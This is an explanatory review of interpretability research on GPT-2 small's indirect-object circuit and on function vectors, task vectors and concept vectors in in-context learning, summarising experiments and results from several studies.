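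If the sentence begins "When Mary and John", searching for the name after "and" would lead to "John". Ge and colleagues found that "Mary" in this position activates a feature that GPT-4 described as marking the likely main topic. The repetition of "John" suppresses the search, and the model retrieves the main topic, "Mary".

The important heads were largely the same for both prompts and largely matched the published circuit. The same heads can therefore be important for two sentences while carrying different information. This fits Kissane and colleagues' proposal that the position signal depends on the word "and". However, Ge and colleagues call their own interpretation non-rigorous and warn that it might not generalise beyond the prompts they traced.

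### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in under 1% of sentences of the original kind. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model more than 99% of the time without explaining any of its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by measuring agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

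With all other heads mean-ablated, the published 26-head circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the correct name on the other 84.8% of the model's errors. Circuits found by three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, although all three methods were meant to match the model's full output, not just its correct answers.

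The model's errors tend to have narrow margins, so a slight difference between the circuit and the model might reverse them. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. The published circuit reproduced 94.9% of those correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors, so it systematically favours the correct name. This is probably because averaging the other heads removes influences that depend on the particular names and objects in a sentence, some of which push the model towards the wrong name.

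The researchers next searched for the missing influences. They used 60,000 prompts, including 640 that the model got wrong, to choose heads at particular token positions to add to the circuit. They made 63 additions to the original 26, then tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong.

| | Published circuit | Revised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reproduced | 14.2% (32) | 75.1% (169) |
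| Agreement on correct answers | 99.34% | 98.93% |

A larger circuit is bound to resemble the full model more closely. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the model's errors, so size explains part of the gain but not most of it. Shifting the published circuit's output towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%, with the same loss of correct answers. The revised circuit makes many of the same mistakes as the model, which is harder than matching the number of mistakes.

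Zhang and colleagues traced the 137 additional errors to two influences, the main one being the object. In a sentence that ends "gave a bone to", the added heads pick up information from "bone" that changes what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. When the researchers replaced this information with what the heads would have picked up from "snack", the circuit gave the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects the answer largely through heads already in the original circuit, although nobody knows which property of the word matters.

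The other influence comes from five heads in the first layer, which change how the model represents the right name, "Mary", and so change the keys that later heads use to find it. Restoring these altered keys in the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The original analysis left out these keys because they can't contain the answer, but they can still affect how easily later heads find a name.

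How serious these failures are depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. If the claim is only that these heads let GPT-2 small find the right name, it matters little that the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's errors, since other parts of the model can interfere and cause mistakes. But the published circuit usually doesn't help explain why the model failed on a particular sentence, because the circuit gets that sentence right. Even the revised circuit misses 56 of the 225 errors, and it has more than three times as many parts to explain.

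### Why another study found 80% accuracy

Objects also play a large part in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, in which Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts and found it right on only 79.7% of them. They describe this as within the range of the original results, but the original figure was 99.3%.

The original figure, from Wang and colleagues, compares only the two names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the sentence with its most probable tokens and required the first word to be the right name. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 35% and "John" 1%. This is a success under the original comparison but a failure under the new rule, although the model clearly distinguishes the two names. The difference between the studies is therefore not evidence that the circuit fails on a fifth of sentences.

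Most of the failures involved a single object. When the sentence ended "gave the keys to", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts, or 93.3%. With the seven other objects, it failed on 19 of 255, or 7.5%. One possible reason is that "the" is a natural next word, as in "gave the keys to the landlord". The scoring rule treats this the same as choosing the wrong person.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder on the input to layer 8 to look for features that were more active in failures than in successes. The strongest of 24,576 features was labeled "cryptographic keys" and was about 56 times as active on failed prompts, but it mostly indicates that the word "keys" is present. Removing it from the residual stream didn't help, as accuracy on the 45 prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. There is therefore little evidence that GPT-2 small fails because it confuses house keys with encryption keys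 and loses track of the people. When the researchers generated new prompts with other random seeds, sentences about keys still failed at least 75% of the time, but a different feature was strongest in all four new runs.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed only one feature at one layer, so a different or larger set of features could still be responsible. Zhang and colleagues give better evidence that objects influence the choice between the names, because they scored only the two names and changed the answer by intervening on the object's information.

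### Other models and tasks

Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small. It also had a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name, so they can't all be name movers like those in GPT-2 small.

Researchers later described circuits by hand for other models and tasks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these. It includes a 2024 analysis by Tigges and colleagues of the same task in Pythia-160M, where the circuit has 14 heads in seven groups. It also includes a circuit that Merullo and colleagues described for a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 medium, which has 27 heads in three groups.

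Familiar labels don't always fit well in a new model. Tigges and colleagues had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may still attend mainly to the previous token in sentences about Mary and John, but the label doesn't describe what it does in general.

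Circuits for different tasks can also share parts without being interchangeable. Induction heads, for example, belong to GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit and also continue repeated sequences. But when Rai and colleagues mixed repeated sequences with indirect-object sentences, the circuits they found for one task scored near zero on almost all examples of the other.

### A published circuit as a test for AI researchers

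This circuit is so well documented that it seems an ideal test for AI systems that do interpretability research. Haklay and colleagues built one on Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it example prompts and a list of heads, let it design experiments to work out what each head does, and had GPT-5 compare its explanations with the published ones. The system seemed competitive with human experts on six circuits from earlier studies.

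They then asked Claude to describe the circuit without running any experiments. It listed the classes and most of the individual heads from memory, including all four S-inhibition heads. It also made mistakes, such as listing head 2.2, a previous-token head, as a duplicate-token head. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

During the experiments, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different words from the original paper. To test whether it was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance dropped substantially only when more than 70% of the mix was shuffled. Claude was therefore using the evidence to some extent, but its good performance with less shuffling could have come from memory or from patterns still visible in the mixed results. Models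 trained since then have had at least as much opportunity to memorise the circuit, so reproducing it is weak evidence that an AI system could discover a new one.

Haklay and colleagues suggest a way to test a grouping of heads without comparing it to a published one. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They exchanged the matrices that determine where each head attends, then separately those that determine what it copies, and used the average change in predictions as the distance between the heads. In a good grouping, heads should be close to others in their own group and far from the rest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published classes for GPT-2 small scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups and an average of 0.03 for the AI system's groups. This gives the published classes some independent support, but 0.21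 is a modest score, and the boundaries between the classes are evidently not sharp.

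## Function vectors: how they are extracted and what they do

GPT-2 small learned to identify indirect objects during training, and its circuit does only that task, when the wording allows. Larger models can also pick up a task from the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast: slow, good:", a model such as GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, will usually continue with "bad", even though the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. If the examples pair countries with capitals instead, the same weights produce capitals. Doing a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

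A model could do this by comparing "good" with each example afresh, with no internal representation of the task apart from the examples. Or it could first work out the task, hold it in an internal state, and then apply it to "good". In the second case, researchers should be able to extract that state, add it while the model processes a prompt with no examples, and still get opposites.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a crude version of this test. They averaged GPT-J's residual-stream vector after layer 12 at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added the average to prompts that contained only a new word. The model gave the opposite in 24.3% of cases. The average evidently contained some information about the task, but a residual stream also contains much unrelated information, so they looked for the components that had added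 the task information.

### From examples to a vector

Attention heads are the only components that can bring information from the examples to the last token, so the search covered only heads. Write $a_{\ell j}(p)$ for what head $j$ in layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream at the last token of prompt $p$. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each task $t$, they collect a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly. They average each head's output over them:

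$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

2. They make prompts $\tilde p$ with shuffled answers, such as "hot: slow, tall: cold, fast: short, good:". These have the same format and the same kinds of words but no consistent rule.
3. They run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

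$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

4. They average this gain, the causal indirect effect, over shuffled prompts and then over tasks. In GPT-J they used 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks.
5. They take the set $\mathcal A$ of heads with the largest average gains and sum those heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector:

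$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

This example uses made-up probabilities for one head. On the shuffled prompt above, the model gives "bad" a probability of 0.04. Replacing the head's output with its average antonym output raises that to 0.10, a gain of 0.06. On a second shuffled antonym prompt, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.08 to 0.10, a gain of 0.02, so the head's average gain on antonyms is 0.04. If its average gain on capitals is 0.06, its score over the two tasks is 0.05.

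That would be a high score, since the best head in GPT-J scored about 0.053 and the best in Llama 2 70B, a much larger model from Meta, scored about 0.037. No single head restores performance on the task, so the last step adds several together. In GPT-J, accuracy on most tasks levelled off at around ten heads out of 448, so Todd and colleagues used ten. For Llama 2 70B they used 100 out of 5,120.

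Because the scores are averages over tasks, every task's vector uses the same heads. The antonym vector and the capitals vector differ only in what those heads output on the two kinds of prompt. Most of the heads are in the early-middle layers, and from the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the examples ("cold", "short", "slow"). Some of them are also induction heads.

To use the vector, the researchers add it to the residual stream at the last token, after one chosen layer:

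$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t.$$

Adding a function vector puts the outputs of heads from several layers into a single layer, which the model never does by itself. As a check, the researchers also added each head's average output in that head's own layer. The results were about the same on most tasks, though worse for translation into French and better for the past tense.

### Accuracy with the vector added

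The main results cover six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating English into French, and forming past tenses and plurals. The researchers added the vector about a third of the way through each model. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
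|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures include only items that the model gets right when it sees ten correct examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector recovers, not how good the model is at the task. If a model solved 80 of 100 items with examples, a score of 57.5% would mean that it solved 46 of those 80 with the vector. When Todd and colleagues included all items, the results for GPT-J fell only slightly, and only on a few tasks. Scoring is also lenient on long answers, because only the first token has to be right.

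Models do fairly well on shuffled examples even without the vector, because wrong answers still show what kind of answer is expected. A list that pairs France with Tokyo and Japan with Rome shows that the answer should be a capital city. This is probably also why the vector works better on these prompts than on a bare word. The examples already establish the format and the kind of answer, so the vector mostly has to supply the rule.

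Accuracy varied widely between tasks. In a later experiment on GPT-J, with no examples in the prompt, the vector gave 83.2% accuracy on capitals, 48.2% on antonyms and 19.7% on past tenses. On 34 further tasks, accuracy without examples averaged 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. With shuffled examples, it averaged 80.4% and 93.0%. These tasks include naming the country of a landmark and picking the one fruit out of a list of animals. For a few others, such as giving synonyms or judging the sentiment of a film review, the vector had very little effect in GPT-J.

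### Other formats and ordinary sentences

The averages that make up a function vector keep whatever the prompts have in common, including their layout as well as the task, so the vector might work only in prompts with the same layout. Todd and colleagues tested vectors from prompts in one question-and-answer format in 20 others, with different labels and separators. Adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0% without examples, and from 32.3% to 76.2% with shuffled examples. The vector clearly carries more than a layout, though both results are lower than in the original format and vary a good deal between formats.

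Ordinary sentences are a harder test. The researchers put a word into a sentence such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" and had GPT-J generate five more tokens. The correct antonym appeared in 0.3% of these continuations without the antonym vector and in 67.7% with it. Across five such sentences, the rate with the vector ranged from 46.0% to 67.7%.

One of the five is "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", which calls for a synonym, while the vector produces antonyms. When x is "injure", GPT-J normally continues with "harm", but with the antonym vector it continued with "heal". Over all test words, it gave the antonym 52.7% of the time with the vector. The vector can therefore override an explicit request in the text.

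The capitals vector changed GPT-J's completion of "If you ever travel to Italy, you have to visit" from Florence to Rome. With the vector, the right capital appeared within ten tokens 70.4% of the time for this sentence, up from 23.2% without it.

These tests are a little easier than the ones with bare words, because the answer can appear anywhere in the continuation and the researchers added the vector at every new token as well as at the end of the prompt. Adding it repeatedly may be why the French vector sometimes had side effects. It led GPT-J to translate "knight" correctly as "chevalier" but then continue in French, although the examples used to make the vector only translated single words.

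### Why the effect fades in late layers

A function vector works best in the early and middle layers. Its effect drops sharply about two thirds of the way through the network and is close to zero near the end. The drop is steepest in the largest models.

A function vector works less well when added at the last layer than when added earlier, which suggests that later heads and MLPs first have to combine it with the query word. Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering the task rather than performing it. A vector added early normally stays in the residual stream to the end, so if a function vector worked by directly raising the logits of the right answers, adding it at the last layer would work just as well.

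Antonyms make it possible to say exactly what goes wrong at the end. Suppose that the model sees "big" in one prompt and "small" in another, and that without help it tends to repeat the word it was given. Define

$$m_1 = \mathrm{logit}(\text{small}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{big}) \ \text{ after "big"}, \qquad m_2 = \mathrm{logit}(\text{big}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{small}) \ \text{ after "small"}.$$

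Both margins are negative, and both must become positive. Suppose we add a fixed vector after the last layer. The only step left is the unembedding, which takes weighted sums, so (ignoring the final rescaling) the vector changes $\mathrm{logit}(\text{small}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{big})$ by the same amount $c$ in both prompts. The new margins are $m_1 + c$ and $m_2 - c$. Their sum is still $m_1 + m_2$, which is negative, so no choice of $c$ makes both positive. A fixed vector can turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big" only if some nonlinear step comes after it.

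This also separates function vectors from the well-known word-vector offsets of older language systems. In those systems, the difference between the vectors for "France" and "Paris" is roughly the same as between "Italy" and "Rome", so adding one fixed offset turns a country into its capital. No fixed offset can turn each word in an antonym pair into the other. If $e(\text{big}) + v = e(\text{small})$ and $e(\text{small}) + v = e(\text{big})$, then $2v = 0$, so $v$ is zero. The same reasoning rules out a fixed offset for any cyclic task. Yet a function vector for "next item" made GPT-J answer "Monday" to "Sunday" and "a" to "z", where the model alone repeated the input. Merullo and colleagues did find offsets inside transformers that behave like the older kind, but they work best in late layers, whereas function vectors work best in earlier ones.

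The words that a vector promotes also depend on the query. When the query was "South Africa", the capitals vector raised GPT-J's log-probability for "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7, making it about a hundred times as likely. It raised the log-probability of "London" by only 1.3, so the vector does not simply favour capital cities.

The fading alone is weaker evidence than the antonyms, because the researchers added the vector at the same strength in every layer. A fixed addition could matter less in late layers because the residual stream already contains more by then.

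### Task vectors and steering vectors

In the same month, another group published a closely related result. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two separable stages. With examples $S$ and a query $x$, the model's answer would be

$$T([S, x]) = f\big(x;\, \mathcal A(S)\big),$$

where $\mathcal A$ (here a procedure, not a set of heads) turns the examples into a vector and $f$ applies that vector to the query without going back to the examples.

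To test this, they took the whole residual-stream vector at the last arrow of a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". "Plum" is a dummy query, so the vector can't contain the answer to the real query. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the vector at the arrow, at the same layer, with the saved one. They called the saved vector a task vector, a name other researchers had already given to something different, the difference between two models' weights.

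"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, using separate data to choose the best layer for each model. With task vectors, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with examples, while models given neither reached only 10–20%. Results varied by task. In LLaMA 13B, the task vector matched the examples at turning verbs into their "-ing" form (96% for both) but scored 34%, against 50% with examples, at giving the previous letter of the alphabet.

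This doesn't show that a model relies on such a vector when the examples are present, since later layers could still consult them. So Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA examples of one task and inserted the vector for another:

| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, nothing inserted | Accuracy on the vector's task, vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 92% | 77% |
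| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly did the task in the vector, even though every example in the prompt showed some other task. This is good evidence against the model constantly making comparisons with the examples, at least for tasks with one-token answers, the only kind in the study.

A function vector is more specific than a task vector. It comes from a few identified heads, and researchers add it to the residual stream, whereas a task vector replaces everything at that position, useful or not. Hendel and colleagues say they don't explain how the model forms the task vector, and the heads that Todd's group found are part of that explanation. A later study, *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), proposes a practical test that could work for both kinds of vector. Under this test, a vector has formed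 if inserting it gives accuracy close to the level with examples and better than the level without them.

In the function-vector study, adding the average residual-stream vector to GPT-J gave 9.5% accuracy without examples, against 57.5% for the function vector. This comparison doesn't test Hendel's method or show that the whole residual stream works worse in general, because it used a vector averaged over prompts, added it to the old state instead of replacing that state, and did so at a fixed layer.

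Steering vectors are also closely related to function vectors. They push the output towards some property, as the Golden Gate Bridge direction did in Claude. A function vector instead carries a relation between input and output, so the same vector yields "cold" for "hot" and "slow" for "fast". Both are added in the same way, and the boundary between them isn't sharp. For example, the French vector acted as a steering vector when it made GPT-J continue in French after translating the word.

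### Relations between objects in pictures

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) lists studies that found task vectors in models of images as well as text. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) applied the function-vector procedure to OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, which take both images and text as input. Each example consists of a picture, the name of one object in it and the name of a second object related to the first in some way, such as being above it. After four examples, the model receives a new picture and one object's name, and must name the object that has the same relation to it.

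Instead of shuffled answers, the researchers used examples in which the second object was above, below, left and right of the first, once each, so that no single relation fitted them all. For each relation, they chose the ten heads with the largest effects, again mostly in the middle layers.

The vectors themselves barely improved accuracy. On artificial pictures with objects absent from the earlier data, Qwen3-VL identified the right object 21.3% of the time with four examples and 23.3% with the function vector. Each picture held five objects besides the one named in the prompt, so random guessing among them would give 20%. OpenFlamingo scored 9.4% with examples and 11% with the vector. A function vector is unlikely to recover an ability that the model barely shows with examples.

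Fu and colleagues then adjusted the vectors by gradient descent on 1,000 training pictures, leaving the model's weights fixed. Accuracy on the new objects rose to 72.2% in Qwen3-VL, but only to 13.6% in OpenFlamingo. Weighted sums of the vectors also helped with diagonal relations such as "above left". The Qwen3-VL result shows that the model can find the right object if the right vector is present. It is much weaker evidence that the model forms such a vector by itself, because training could change the extracted vector into whatever gave the best answers.

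### Choosing heads without patching

Scoring every head by patching takes a lot of compute. GPT-J requires about 200,000 patched runs (448 heads times 450 shuffled prompts). *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) proposes a way to choose the heads that takes less compute.

They start from a forecast of what each head normally does. From a pass over ordinary text, they estimate how much attention a head usually gives to each type of token and what it usually copies from it. These averages predict the head's typical output at, say, a colon. If the examples end in a colon, the researchers compare the head's average output there with the forecast:

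$$r_{\ell j} = \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat a_{\ell j}(\text{":"}).$$

If a head's output on antonym prompts is far from its usual output at colons, the head is probably responding to the examples. This method picks the ten heads with the longest difference vectors $r_{\ell j}$ and adds up those vectors instead of the raw averages. It takes one forward pass per prompt, with no shuffled prompts or patching.

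The two methods differ both in which heads they choose and in what they add up, so Adler and colleagues tested all four combinations. These are the percentages of correct answers without examples in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, over 120 test queries per task:

| Task | Patching heads, raw averages | Patching heads, differences | Mean-field heads, raw averages | Mean-field heads, differences |
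|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57 | 82 | 79 | 76 |
| Capital | 91 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| Past tense | 47 | 87 | 96 | 93 |
| Country's language | 27 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| Country's currency | 7 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| English to French | 0 | 10 | 38 | 26 |

The paper's abstract describes the mean-field choice of heads as comparable to patching. This is fair on average, since the original method (first column) scores 38% and the full mean-field method (last column) scores 39%. But the two methods fail on different tasks. The mean-field heads are useless for capitals and currencies, and the original method gets no translations right.

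When patching chose the heads, taking differences works better than raw averages on five of the six tasks and equally well on the sixth. Patching with differences averages 58%, the best of the four combinations. With mean-field heads, taking differences doesn't help on any task. One possible reason is that some heads chosen by patching also produce a lot of output unrelated to the task, which the subtraction removes, while the mean-field method has already selected heads whose output is unusual.

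In Gemma, the patching and mean-field methods shared only two or three of their ten heads. The patching heads were in layers 12 to 15 and the mean-field heads in layers 6 to 9, yet both sets could produce antonyms and past tenses. The success of a function vector therefore doesn't show that its heads are the only ones that carry the task. In GPT-J, the methods shared four to seven heads and tied in accuracy on every task.

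In GPT-2 small, by contrast, no vector from either method made the model answer correctly without examples in the prompt, although it answered 73% of queries correctly across five simple tasks when given examples. Adding the difference vector for capitals made it name a capital city on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. The vector set the kind of answer but not its relation to the query, which is closer to what a steering vector does.

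## What a function vector contains, and how much of in-context learning it explains

Adding the capitals vector makes GPT-J name capitals, but that doesn't show what the vector contains. One way to find out is to skip the rest of the network, apply the unembedding to the vector itself, and look at which tokens get the highest scores. Todd and colleagues did this for six tasks:

| Task | Highest-scoring tokens |
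|---|---|
| Capitals | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Plurals | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| Past tense | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Capitalising a word | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| Antonyms | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| English to French | fragments such as "masc" and "embr" |

Four of the vectors favour words that could be answers. The antonym vector favours words about reversal, and the French vector gives nonsense.

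A vector might therefore be little more than a list of likely answers, from which later layers pick the one that suits the query. To test this, the researchers kept only the 100 most probable tokens from each decoded vector and searched for a new vector that decodes to the same probabilities:

$$\hat v = \arg\min_v \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_{100},\, D(v)\big).$$

Here $D(v)$ is the distribution that $v$ decodes to, $Q_{100}$ is the original vector's distribution restricted to its top 100 tokens, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two match. They also tried matching all of the roughly 50,000 tokens. These are GPT-J's percentages of correct answers with each vector and no examples:

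| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Capitals | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Plurals | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

The rebuilt vectors matched the top 100 tokens almost perfectly, so a poor match doesn't explain the failures. Two vectors can promote the same 100 tokens while only one triggers the task. The capitals task is a partial exception, perhaps because a list of likely answers is more useful when few answers are possible.

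The missing part could be something other than an abstract description of the task. Decoding shows what a vector would do just before the output, but the researchers add it about a third of the way through the network, where later heads and MLPs can respond to directions that hardly affect any word's score when decoded. Decoding also includes the final rescaling step, which discards the vector's length, so a rebuilt vector can point in the right direction and still be too short or too long to work. Some of the missing information may also be in the thousands of lower-ranked tokens. Using all of them restored most of the accuracy on antonyms and French but made the capitals vector worse, though the results for capitals varied a lot between runs.

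### Building a task from other tasks

If a function vector describes a task in parts, researchers should be able to exchange one part for another. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France), and giving the capital of the first item (Rome). They then combined these into a vector for a fourth task, giving the capital of the last item (Paris):

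$$v^{*}_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}.$$

This should work if each vector is the sum of a part that selects an item and a part that says what to do with it. Write the parts as $s$ and $t$. The right-hand side is then

$$(s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{copy}}) + (s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{capital}}) - (s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{copy}}) = s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{capital}}.$$

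Geometrically, the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram, and any three of them determine the fourth.

These are GPT-J's accuracies on eight such tasks, over all items and not just the ones it gets right with examples:

| Task, applied to the last item | Ten examples | Vector extracted from examples | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Company behind a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
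| Capitalise first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

On the first three tasks, the composed vector works better than ten examples. GPT-J evidently encodes many capitals that it fails to output when it has to infer from the examples both which item to use and what to do with it. The composed vector also does at least as well as the extracted one on every task except French, where either the parts of the task don't separate in this way or one of the three vectors used to compose it is poor.

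Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word from the context and transforming it may involve separate mechanisms, and that a vector can trigger each one. Adding vectors together works on some tasks, which supports this idea for those tasks. But on past tenses and plurals, the composed vector recovers only about a third of the accuracy that the model reaches with in-context examples, so addition is at best a rough description of how these vectors combine.

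### The same relation in another format

A vector that represents the antonym relation itself should be similar whether a prompt asks for the opposite of "hot" in English, asks the same question in French, or offers four choices. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and cause and effect, in two Llama and two Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

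Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Within one question type, vectors from Llama 3.1 70B had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, although the prompts covered all seven relations. Most of each vector therefore reflects the question format, and the relation must be in the smaller differences between vectors. This fits Adler and colleagues' finding that subtracting a head's usual output often made a function vector work better.

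The comparison is somewhat unfair to function vectors. A multiple-choice answer is a letter, so the model has to do something different at the last token even when the relation is the same. But the heads didn't depend on the format in the same way, since the researchers identified the same function-vector heads when they patched activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones.

They also looked for heads whose output does reflect the relation across formats. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts in a set of 1,050, and gave it a high score if the outputs tended to be more similar when the two prompts had the same relation. They call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads are in similar layers to the function-vector heads but are mostly not the same heads. In every model, the top ten of each kind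 had at most one head in common.

Because the researchers chose these heads for being consistent across formats, the consistency of the resulting vectors is unsurprising. A better test is whether the vectors can steer the model. The researchers wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two examples of translation into French, so that the model would normally translate the next word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. These are the largest increases, in percentage points, after adding an antonym vector:

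| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts carried both the relation and the language. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model towards French almost as strongly, so the language part seems to represent something like "foreign" rather than "French".

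Across all the prompts, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects, but did almost nothing in prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that a function vector can start a task, while a concept vector can only strengthen one already in the prompt. They also say the concept heads may be a backup that plays little part in normal in-context learning. Either way, a function vector for antonyms seems to represent something like "give the opposite in this form", which is less abstract than the relation itself.

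### Where a vector fails although the model succeeds

Most of the tasks so far map one word to another. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tried two tasks that involve whole sentences. One is to find the negation word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". The other is to find its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates (here, "call customer service often"). They used GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, and tested the vectors only on sentences that the model got right when given ten examples.

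Function vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen at finding the negation word. Accuracy at finding the scope of the negation with function or task vectors ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model and the form of the answer.

The success is less impressive than it looks, because the dataset has only three negation words ("not", "no" and "n't"), so a vector that only made these words more likely could do well. Even with ten examples, neither model beat a simple baseline that was right 64.7% of the time.

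The failure is more informative because it shows that a model can succeed at a task from examples without forming a vector that these methods can extract and reuse. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that answers of several words may be hard for a vector to convey, but the GPT-J vectors also did poorly when the answer was only the last word of the scope. The model can find the scope in these sentences when the examples are present. Perhaps the method missed some of the heads that matter, or perhaps the model needs to go back to the examples while it processes the sentence. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

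### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before researchers found function vectors, many thought induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head by two scores. The induction score measures how strongly a head attends like an induction head on repeated random sequences, and the function-vector score is the patching score that Todd and colleagues used to choose heads.

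Seven of the models had no head in the top 2% of both rankings, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that help carry function vectors.

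To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads intact, then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy on ten-example tasks no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

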